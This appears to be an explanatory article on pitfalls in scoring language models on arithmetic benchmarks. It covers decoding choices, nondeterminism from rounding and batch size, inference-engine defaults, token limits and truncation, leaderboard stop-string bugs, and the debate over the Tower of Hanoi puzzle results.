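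A higher temperature helps a model leave a loop but doesn't correct the probabilities that caused the loop. At a temperature of 1, the network trained on detours needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. OpenThinker3's responses also remained longer than QwQ-32B's at high temperatures. Longer responses are more likely to hit the token limit, so sampling doesn't remove the problem completely.

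Another possible remedy is a repetition penalty, which makes the engine less likely to reuse tokens. It is a poor fit for arithmetic because a solution has to repeat numbers from one step to the next. When Song and colleagues varied the penalty for Llama-3-8B, the model's GSM8K score was highest at 0.9, a value that encourages reuse, and fell as the penalty increased.

### When greedy decoding is a sound choice

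Greedy decoding works well when responses are short and the model doesn't loop, as with bare sums where the model writes only the answer and most GSM8K solutions from ordinary instruction-trained models. Verma's greedy runs of Qwen3-8B reached 93.18% on GSM8K despite Qwen's warning, presumably because thinking mode was off, given that 1,024 tokens were enough. An evaluator can check for problems by counting the responses that repeat themselves or end at the token limit.

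Greedy decoding is also a reasonable choice when the experiment isn't about the model's ability. An evaluator comparing extractors needs one fixed set of responses, and it matters little how the model produced them. When checking whether a software update changed anything, greedy responses from before and after are easier to compare than sampled ones, even if they aren't perfectly repeatable. And if a product will use greedy decoding, its developers should test it that way and include any responses that get stuck in loops.

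Reproducibility alone is a weaker reason to use greedy decoding. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that sampling improved both the new model and the model it was based on, mainly by reducing repetition. Its main results still use greedy decoding, to keep the work reproducible and avoid overstating the new model's performance. Greedy decoding does keep the absolute scores modest. But if one model repeats itself more than the other, the difference between their scores partly measures repetition. An average over many samples would also have been nearly as reproducible.

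Evaluators can't request greedy decoding from some recent commercial models. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, and it plans to return an error for them in future generations. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* also tells developers to remove these settings. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 changes any of these settings from the default, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the settings can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5.

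A table that compares an open model's greedy score with a score from one of these models therefore mixes two measures. The greedy score is based on whether the model's greedy output was correct, while the other is based on one sampled answer, or an average over several, under settings that the company chose. Sampling the open model at its developers' recommended settings and reporting pass@1 for both makes the comparison fairer, because each score then estimates how often a single attempt succeeds.

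## Why can the same model score differently on a repeated run?

A model can score differently on two runs of the same test, even with the same prompts and temperature. With sampling, the model draws different tokens each time. Even with greedy decoding, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. If the second run uses another inference engine, that engine's default settings may also change the prompt or the decoding rule without the evaluator noticing.

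### Random draws

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of solving each of *n* independent problems. The standard error, which measures how far its score typically falls from *p*, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a model at 30% on the 30 AIME problems of one year, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. For a model at 93% on the 1,319 GSM8K problems, it is 0.7 points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors, so the AIME score could easily fall anywhere from 13% to 47%. The formula is less reliable for small tests and extreme scores. If a model solves all 30 problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never make a mistake.

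The formula also includes variation from which problems are on the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this from variation in the model's answers. When the problems stay the same, only the answers vary between runs, so the scores usually vary by less than the formula suggests. For example, a model that always solves nine AIME problems and never solves the other 21 scores 30% every time. If it always solves six, never solves 18 and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other six, it still averages 30%, but its scores have a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

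Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper figure is too high for AIME, because the standard deviation for 30 independent problems is at most 9.1 points, which occurs when the model has a 50% chance of solving each one. The 15 points may be the gap between a model's best and worst runs, which is usually three to four standard deviations over 20 runs. Their main results, based on ten runs per model, show no standard deviation above 8.9 points on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model had a standard deviation of 6.3 points on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on MATH-500.

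Averaging *K* runs divides this variation by √*K*, so ten runs would reduce the 6.3 points to 2.0. More runs don't reduce the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured both kinds of variation on a programming test and found that differences between questions accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model. Repeated runs could therefore remove at most 5% to 41% of it.

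### How rounding changes greedy text

A repeated run often produces different text even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, because computers round numbers as they add them.

Language models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. If a computer keeps three decimal digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

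BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use, keeps only two to three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0. The exact sum is 1.0043. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven decimal digits, both orders give the same result.

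A difference this small can change a whole response:

1. To compute the score of each possible next token, the model adds up many long lists of products. The graphics processor (GPU) may split a list into parts and add the parts separately. The split can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, which is how many requests the engine processes together.
2. A different split leads to different rounding, and so to slightly different token probabilities.
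3. The most likely token usually stays the same, but two nearly tied tokens can swap places. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.
4. Every later token depends on the one chosen, so the two responses continue differently and may reach different answers.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that token probabilities shifted most when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 and 1. The temperature formula predicts this pattern. If rounding changes a token's raw score by a small amount *d*, its probability *p* changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*, which is 0.25*d* at *p* = 0.5 and 0.01*d* at *p* = 0.99. Rounding will therefore rarely change the digit after "48 + 24 =" if the model is almost certain of it. It is more likely to change the choice between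 two ways of starting a solution, and a long response contains more such choices.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

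Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the timing of the GPU's parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results. It attributes the changes to batch size instead. A busy server groups each request with others that arrive at the same time, and the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, split their sums differently for different batch sizes. When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 of the model's responses were identical.

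That result strongly favours the batch-size explanation, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also reports that timing-dependent additions are uncommon in modern inference. Yuan and colleagues' experiments can't settle the question because they varied the batch size and hardware instead of repeating one setting. If the batch-size explanation is right, an evaluator may get identical text every time on one machine with fixed batches, but different text on another machine.

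### How much rounding moves the score

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these settings, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
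| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

In BF16, the distilled Qwen model's greedy scores on AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, higher than the 6.3 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the same model under sampling. The 9.15 is a rough estimate because it comes from 12 scores, and one group of settings contributed much of it. With four L40S GPUs, the standard deviation across three batch sizes was 13.5 points, compared with 3.3 to 5.8 in the other hardware groups.

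The two distilled models are reasoning models and write much longer responses than the other two. In BF16, the length of the distilled Qwen model's response to the same AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Greedy decoding also makes such models prone to loops, so a flipped token may sometimes determine whether a response gets stuck in one.

Yuan and colleagues also report that rounding makes sampled scores less stable, but their evidence for this is weaker because random sampling alone could explain the spread they measured. For the distilled Qwen model in BF16, the standard deviation of AIME scores across six settings was 1.7 points when each score averaged 16 runs and 0.4 when each averaged 64. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, random sampling alone would produce about 1.6 and 0.8.

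Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computer clusters with different GPUs and memory. They sampled the models' answers and averaged the scores over several seeds on each cluster. AIME 2024 scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 for the distilled Qwen model. If they averaged ten runs per cluster, as they usually did for AIME, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between the highest and lowest cluster averages. The hardware may have added to the differences, but probably by much less than 8 points.

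On GSM8K, rounding can change much of the text but have little effect on the score. Within the same engine, Verma switched Qwen3-8B between FlashAttention and FlashInfer, two sets of kernels that perform the same step of the model's calculation. With greedy decoding and a 512-token limit, 55.1% of the responses to 256 problems changed. Repeating the run with the same kernels changed only 0.86%, so the switch caused nearly all of the difference. Accuracy was 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a net difference of six problems, which is too few to show that one set of kernels gives better answers.

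Verma compared individual answers with and without prefix caching, which saves time by reusing calculations for text that prompts share. Turning it on changed 46.9% of Qwen3-8B's responses across five sets of 200 GSM8K problems. About 1.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

Changes in individual answers between runs cancel out better on a large test. Suppose 3% of GSM8K answers change between two runs, each equally likely to become right or wrong. About 40 of the 1,319 answers change, but the net difference is typically about six problems, or 0.5 points. If a third of the 30 AIME answers change in the same way, the net difference is typically about three problems, or 10 points.

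Evaluators can prevent most rounding differences, but doing so takes more memory or time. FP32 takes twice as much of both as BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as repeatable. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, batch-invariant kernels increased the time for 1,000 short responses from 26 to 42 seconds. *CoRun* (2026) found that such kernels made three common operations 2.12 to 5.61 times slower. Two popular engines, vLLM and SGLang, support them, but *LLM-42* (2026) reports that people mostly use them for debugging and verification. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the kernels also don't guarantee the same result on different types of GPU.

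Making a model's output repeatable doesn't make its score more accurate. If two tokens are nearly tied, fixing the order of additions makes the model choose the same one every time, but the choice is still close to arbitrary. A single greedy run on AIME can therefore be repeatable and still score several points above or below the average across equally reasonable hardware settings.

### Default settings in inference engines

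Inference engines also differ in ways unrelated to rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models in five engines and in Hugging Face's transformers library, which served as the reference. They used the same GPU and prompts, with 16-bit precision and greedy decoding, and processed one request at a time so that batch size couldn't affect the results. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

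| Engine | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 90.83 | 91.74 | 84.23 | 78.47 |
| vLLM | 90.47 | 91.72 | 83.85 | 78.32 |
| SGLang | 90.45 | 91.74 | 84.23 | 78.24 |
| llama.cpp | 90.45 | 91.74 | 84.15 | 78.24 |
| LMDeploy | 90.45 | 91.79 | 84.53 | 73.54 |
| Ollama | 90.75 | 91.81 | 74.30 | 61.87 |

The distilled Qwen model's accuracy ranged from 61.87% to 78.47%, while Qwen3 4B's varied by only 0.38 points. Most scores in each column are close together, and the large differences come from Ollama and, for one model, LMDeploy.

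Pape and colleagues traced these differences mainly to two defaults. Ollama adds a start-of-text token to the front of the prompt, even when the evaluator has already formatted the prompt and asked Ollama not to change it. Removing this token raised accuracy by 8.34 points for Llama and 7.35 for the distilled Qwen model. LMDeploy also adds a start token for the distilled model, and removing it raised that model's score from 73.54% to 78.24%, level with SGLang and llama.cpp. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its prompt format doesn't use a start token.

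Ollama also applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which is poorly suited to arithmetic. Turning the penalty off raised the distilled model's accuracy by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67, and left Qwen3 4B's unchanged. The distilled model's separate gains from removing the token and the penalty add up to 19.02 points, more than the full 16.60-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap.

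The engines' speed optimizations had much smaller effects. Turning off prefix caching changed GSM8K scores by at most 1.06 points. LMDeploy normally chooses arbitrarily between exactly tied tokens, and changing how it chooses moved scores by less than half a point.

Repeated runs can't reveal a problem with the default settings. Pape and colleagues ran every combination with 12 seeds, and the distilled model's score on Ollama had a standard deviation of 0.00. An evaluator who used only Ollama would have seen a stable 61.87% and had no reason to doubt it. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 didn't expose the problem either, since the model still averaged 61.70% on Ollama.

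Readers of published results often can't check for this problem. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and identified 9,018 whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 that didn't link to code, only 36% named the engine. Many of the others shared their code, but nearly a third of the GitHub repositories with usable code didn't specify the software it needed.

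## How do token limits turn correct work into failures?

An evaluator can also inherit a token limit without noticing. Verma traces short limits to tests whose answers are a single letter, a label or a short phrase, which need only a few tokens. A word problem needs more because the model writes its working before the answer. If the evaluator keeps the old limit, many responses end before the answer and usually count as failures, even if every step so far was right.

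### From 8 tokens to 4,096

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the full GSM8K test set with greedy decoding and changed only the token limit. A second sweep extended the range to higher limits and recorded the average response length.

| Token limit | Truncated | Accuracy, first sweep | Accuracy, second sweep | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% | – | – |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% | – | – |
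| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% | – | – |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% | – | – |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% | 51.55% | 235.0 |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% | 91.96% | 286.3 |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% | 93.25% | 290.4 |
| 2,048 | – | – | 93.25% | 290.7 |
| 4,096 | – | – | 93.18% | 293.3 |

Accuracy rises by 87 points as the limit increases from 128 to 512 tokens, because most responses end within that range. When they have enough room to finish, responses average about 290 tokens. A 256-token limit, only 34 tokens below that average, cut off 59.2% of them. Many responses are longer than average, so the average length is a poor guide to a safe limit.

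Verma also compared individual answers on 512 of the problems. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong.

Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens made almost no difference. It changed seven of the 1,319 final answers, one from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The average response grew by only 1%, because a model that has finished doesn't use the spare tokens. A generous limit therefore adds little computation on a test like this, although Verma didn't measure the longest responses, which could still require a lot.

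The figure of 1,024 applies to this model on this test with thinking mode off. When Verma turned thinking on and kept the limit at 256, every response hit the limit and accuracy was 8.4%, because the reasoning used all 256 tokens and left none for the answer. Comparing 8.4% with 51.55% therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes the model worse at arithmetic.

### How a cut-off response can be marked right

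At a limit of 256 tokens, only 538 of the 1,319 responses (40.8%) finished, but the scorer marked 680 (51.55%) right. Even if it marked every finished response right, it must also have marked at least 142 of the 781 truncated ones right.

One explanation is that the model gave its answer and kept writing, so the limit cut off only the extra text. Another is that the working already contained the right answer and the extractor took it from there. If Natalia's solution breaks off after "48 + 24 = 72", the last-number rule returns 72, while a rule that requires a marker returns nothing.

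Some of the matches are probably luck. At 16 tokens, every response hit the limit, but the scorer marked 18 of them right. That leaves little room for working, so either the model wrote the answer almost at once or the scorer found a number that happened to match. Luck may also explain matches in the thinking run, where 8.4% of responses were marked right even though none of them had finished reasoning.

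Truncation can also look like bad arithmetic. If the solution to Natalia's problem is cut off after "half of 48 is 24", the last-number rule returns 24. The results then show a wrong answer but not that the model was one step from the right one. Counting the responses with no readable answer therefore misses some of the truncated ones.

### Count it wrong, leave it out or force an answer

Evaluators can count truncated responses as wrong, exclude them from the results, or make the model give an answer from its unfinished working. To see how the score depends on this choice, let *f* be the share of responses that finish, *r* the share of finished responses marked right, and *u* the share of truncated responses marked right. If all responses stay in the total, then

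accuracy = *f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *u*.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version, *f* × *r*, which assumes that a truncated response is never right. It reports *f* and *r* separately because two models can have the same accuracy for different reasons. In CogniLoad, one of its tests, models have to keep track of several people whose circumstances change. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished but often ran out of tokens. Many other models finished and gave the wrong answer. A higher token limit might help the two Gemini models but would do little for the others.

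Suppose a test has 800 easy problems, which a model solves 98% of the time, and 200 hard ones, which it solves half the time. Without a token limit, it scores 88.4%. Now suppose a limit cuts off 5% of the responses to easy problems and 60% of those to hard ones, 160 in all. Suppose also that the scorer finds no right answers in the truncated text, and that a forced answer is right 35% of the time.

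| Treatment of the 160 truncated responses | Right answers | Responses counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let them finish | 884 | 1,000 | 88.4% |
| Count them as wrong | 785 | 1,000 | 78.5% |
| Exclude them | 785 | 840 | 93.4% |
| Force an answer | 841 | 1,000 | 84.1% |

Counting truncated responses as wrong underestimates what a model can solve. It is the right method for measuring how often the model succeeds within the token limit, for example in a product that has the same limit. It also favours models that write less, so the ranking may change with the limit.

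Scores on Reasoning Gym, a collection of algebra, logic and other reasoning problems, mean little without the token limit. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the small model Qwen3.5-4B on games, mathematics or code and tested them on this collection. Truncated responses stayed in the total and counted as correct if they already contained a readable correct answer. The copy trained on mathematics led at limits of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, but the copy trained on games led by 1.19 points at about 32,000. The original model's score rose from 21.2% at 2,000 tokens to 44.1% at 8,000 and 54.2% at 16,000.

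Excluding truncated responses usually makes the score too high, because harder problems tend to need longer responses. In the example, the hard problems make up 20% of the test but less than 10% of the finished responses. Exclusion also makes comparisons less fair, since each model is scored only on the problems it finished. The effect is small when few responses are missing, as in *Auditing the Judge*.

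Excluding many responses can distort the score substantially. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry answers that contained no separate reasoning. Afterwards, the model often skipped its reasoning on GSM8K too. It scored 80% on all responses but 98% on the 60% that contained complete reasoning. Most of the other responses had empty or missing reasoning and had not hit a limit, but excluding them distorts the score in the same way as excluding truncated ones. The two scores imply that the model solved about 53% of the excluded problems, so the exclusion removes many right answers as well as wrong ones. Twist and colleagues report both scores, which avoids misleading readers.

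### What a forced answer measures

To force an answer, the evaluator cuts off the model's working, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and lets the model complete it. The extractor can nearly always read the result, as it could for Qian and He, but the model might have reached a different answer if it had kept working.

In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) measured the difference on MATH-500. They took complete responses from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, which averaged 2,878 tokens, and kept the first 10% of each. They added the phrase and an opened box, and gave the model up to 64 tokens to fill it. The forced answers were right 34% of the time, compared with 82% when the model finished its working. Across two sizes of Qwen3, with thinking on or off, forcing early answers lowered accuracy by 41 to 62 percentage points.

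Two of the failures show what can go wrong:

- The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100 is −50. The forced answer was 50, without the minus sign, and the model kept giving it even when it had 80% of its working to build on.
- If *f*(*x*) = 2^*x*, then the square root of *f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(1)))) is 256. Applying *f* repeatedly gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the square root of the last number is 256. The forced answer was 4, an intermediate value from the second of the four steps.

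It is unclear how often forced answers are intermediate values from the working. Wang and Zhu examine 208 problems that the model could solve by continuing but not when forced to answer. They class 59% of the forced answers as short random outputs of one or two characters, and 11.5% as near misses. But intermediate values such as 4 and 50 are also that short, so an answer's length can't show whether it is random.

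Forcing an answer does less harm when the working is almost complete. When Wang and Zhu let the model continue freely from the same unfinished text, its success rate was 54 points higher than with forced answers after 10% of the working, but less than 5 points higher after 70%. The gap also depended on the phrase used to force the answer, at 56 to 94 points for phrases without a box and 39 to 45 for phrases with one. Evaluators should therefore report both the stopping point and the phrase.

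Wang and Zhu interpret the gap as evidence that the model has the answer before it can output it. For 70% of the problems, at least six of eight free continuations were correct when started after 10% of the working. But a free continuation has room to do the remaining calculations, so this result doesn't show that the model had already worked out the answer. A model that usually solves these problems from the beginning should also solve them from a tenth of the way through.

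The 82% for finished responses may be too low. The same model scored 91% with thinking off, and the smaller Qwen3-8B reached 96.35% on MATH-500 in Zhou's tests, with thinking on and a limit of 30,000 tokens. A shorter limit or a stricter scorer could have lowered the 82%. If so, forcing reduced accuracy more than the comparison suggests.

### Stop strings that cut through an answer

A stop string can end a response long before the token limit, because the characters the evaluator chose to mark the end may also appear in the working or the answer.

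This happened with DROP, a test in which models read a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate with the facts in it. Hugging Face added DROP to its leaderboard of open models in late 2023, and most models scored below 10 out of 100. The score measured how far the response's words overlapped with the reference answer. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* explains that the software ended every response at the first full stop, which is also the decimal point, so a model that was about to write 12.25 got only as far as 12. Hugging Face and its partners examined five models and found that none had any decimal answers marked correct. In about 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the response matched it up to the cutoff.

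The same stop string let other responses run too long. A user reported in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) that Mistral 7B correctly answered one question with 10, then started a new line and invented a passage about a basketball team. Because no full stop followed the 10, the software kept the invented text up to the end of its first sentence, and the extra words lowered the score. In a separate fault, the clean-up step converted the reference answer to 10.0 but left the model's 10 unchanged because a line break followed it, so the two didn't match.

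Hugging Face tried to repair the saved responses by keeping only the text before the first line break. The new scores matched the models' results on other tests much more closely, but the repair couldn't recover the missing decimals. A better extractor can correct a misread answer in saved text, but the evaluator has to rerun the model when the text is missing. Hugging Face estimated that more than half of the examples would need to be rerun, and it removed DROP from the leaderboard instead.

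GSM8K had a similar problem on the same leaderboard, where the list of stop strings included a colon. A forum post, *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, gives an example in which the model had to find the average of three typing speeds, 47, 52 and 57 words per minute, which is 52. The model correctly wrote that it would add the speeds "and divide by 3:", but the software stopped it at the colon, before the calculation. The scorer marked the response wrong.

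ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, reported scores with and without the colon in the list.

| Model | With the colon | Without the colon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.8% | 90.9% | 5.1 |
| Smaug-Llama-3-70B | 67.8% | 88.9% | 21.1 |

ArkaAbacus appears to have been writing for Abacus.AI, the company behind Smaug, and so had an interest in the correction. But Hugging Face didn't dispute the problem. It replied that it had kept a year-old version of the evaluation software to test every model under the same conditions. It said the overall ranking should be fair because those conditions helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

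The table shows why identical conditions don't guarantee a fair comparison. Smaug is 18 points behind Llama with the colon rule and 2 points behind without it, because the rule mainly hurts models that use colons in their working. Hugging Face later acknowledged in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that the colon "unfairly pushed down" the scores of many wordy models. Some models had scored 0 on GSM8K for this reason but did reasonably well on the leaderboard's next mathematics test, which used harder problems from MATH.

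Counting the responses that hit the token limit wouldn't have revealed either fault, because the affected responses ended well before the limit. Evaluators can find such cases by recording why each response ended and reading some of the unusually short ones.

### When a higher limit doesn't help

Raising the limit worked in Verma's experiment because the unfinished responses were still moving towards an answer, and nearly all of them reached one within 1,024 tokens. But when a response keeps repeating the same steps, extra tokens mostly add more repetition.

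Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that doubling a limit can have almost no effect. They trained many versions of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model to write at different lengths and tested them on MATH-500 and three sets of competition problems. Accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then fell. To check whether truncation at 32,000 tokens explained the fall, they retested the models with a limit of 64,000. Accuracy still fell, and about as many responses hit the new limit as the old one, so most responses that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000.

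Nohara and colleagues don't establish what these responses contained. Repetition is a likely explanation, because they started from a model that Pipis and colleagues found prone to loops. Nohara and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so greedy decoding wasn't the cause. Some responses may instead have kept trying new approaches without settling on an answer.

When raising the token limit barely improves a score, many responses may still be getting cut off. In *GlyphBench*, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the original Qwen3.5-4B's score by only 1.8 points, to 56.0%, but 22.55% of its responses still hit the higher limit. Verma's GSM8K scores, by contrast, levelled off when almost every response had finished.

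Evaluators can look for repetition in the text. Pipis and colleagues counted repeated passages, while Kaiser and colleagues divide the compressed size of a response by its original size, so a response of 10,000 characters that shrinks to 1,000 has a ratio of 0.1. Compression stores repeated text more compactly, so a low ratio suggests repetition, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning is correct. The ratio can also stay high when a model keeps checking the same sum in different words. Rerunning the truncated responses with a higher limit is a more direct test, because those that then finish only needed more tokens.

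When the token limit cuts off an unfinished solution, marking it wrong understates what the model can do with more room. A response stuck in a loop can fairly be marked wrong because the model failed to solve the problem under those decoding settings, although different settings might have prevented the loop.

Some responses that look truncated never reached the token limit. Twist and colleagues trained another small reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B, on the same chemistry answers and then tested it on 256 GSM8K problems. In 55.1% of its responses, the reasoning started but never properly ended. They call all of these truncated, but only 0.4% had reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. In the rest, the model produced its end token before closing the reasoning and giving an answer. On chemistry questions, by contrast, 41.8% of the responses were incomplete and 39.8% had hit the limit. A higher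 limit might have helped with some of the chemistry questions but would have made almost no difference on GSM8K.

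## Do models fail at long calculations, or run out of room?

Longer calculations take more tokens to write out, so a token limit that never affects short sums can cut off every response to long ones. Accuracy then drops to zero, as it would if the model couldn't do the calculations. Researchers have argued over how to tell these two causes apart, most publicly over a set of puzzles that an Apple team published in June 2025.

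### How the working grows

Adding two 20-digit numbers on paper takes 20 column sums. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes 20 × 20 = 400 digit products. Fewer products matter if the numbers contain zeros, so *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) counts only the products of non-zero digits, by multiplying the number of non-zero digits in one number by the number in the other. If all 400 products matter and each takes 10 tokens to write, the model needs 4,000 tokens before it starts adding up the results, and a limit of 2,048 tokens ends the response about halfway through the products.

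At the same rate, the products take 1,960 tokens for 14-digit numbers and 2,250 for 15-digit numbers. Even a model that never made a mistake would score 0% from 15 digits on, and probably a little earlier because the additions also use tokens. Real responses vary in length, so accuracy would fall over several sizes, but still steeply. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues found that forcing an answer just before the limit gives higher scores than a plain cutoff. Forcing an answer would help little here, because half the products would still be missing.

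Tests of real models show accuracy falling steeply as the numbers get longer. In *Beyond Accuracy: Diagnosing Algebraic Reasoning Failures in LLMs* (2026), the leading models stayed above 50% accuracy on multiplication up to 8 digits, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at 4 digits, and every model failed at 15. Either a token limit or a growing number of mistakes could have produced this pattern.

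The number of tokens per step also depends on the model. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives an example in which Phi-4 added eight numbers in 272 tokens, while its reasoning version used 4,837, many of them to recheck its work. A limit of 4,096 tokens would have cut off only the reasoning version's response.

### GPT-5 on binary addition

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) show how unevenly truncation can affect different problem sizes. They asked GPT-5 to add pairs of binary numbers, with 128 problems at each of eight lengths from 8 to 128 digits, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The token limit was at least 4,096 and several times the length of a correct answer, with extra room for reasoning. Responses that ran out of tokens counted as wrong.

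At medium reasoning effort, between 3% and 25% of responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format. Most of these involved numbers of intermediate length. As a result, in three of the four formats, accuracy didn't fall steadily as the numbers grew. Excluding the truncated responses would raise accuracy at some intermediate lengths by up to 58 percentage points.

Truncation was spread unevenly across lengths. If a share *t* of the responses is truncated and all of those count as wrong, excluding them can raise accuracy by at most *t*. The largest gain therefore implies that at least 58% of the responses were truncated at one length, even though no format had more than 25% truncated overall.

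Altabaa and colleagues graded a task "Easy" if a model reached 90% accuracy at the largest size, here 128 digits, and "Hard" otherwise. Excluding the truncated responses changed none of the grades, which supports their conclusions. But the grades don't reflect accuracy at intermediate lengths, where most of the truncation happened. A reader who used the accuracy curve to estimate how long a sum GPT-5 can do would get a very different answer depending on how the truncated responses were treated.

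### Apple's puzzles and the reply

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. A larger disk can never rest on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

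The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to write out every move. A simulator checked the moves, and a single illegal one made the whole answer wrong. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became very hard. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

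Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had confused reasoning with the length of the output. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. The main objections are that long solutions risk exceeding the token limit and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

The first objection can be checked with arithmetic. Lawsen counts about 10 tokens per move, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 had a limit of 64,000 tokens.

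| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits in 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, if the reasoning is short |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

The limit makes success impossible with 13 or more disks, but it can't explain a collapse at eight. An early version of the reply put the maximum at six or seven disks, which would have matched the collapse almost exactly, but it assumed that models rewrote the full list after every move. After other researchers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the estimate and acknowledged that most models had failed well before the limit.

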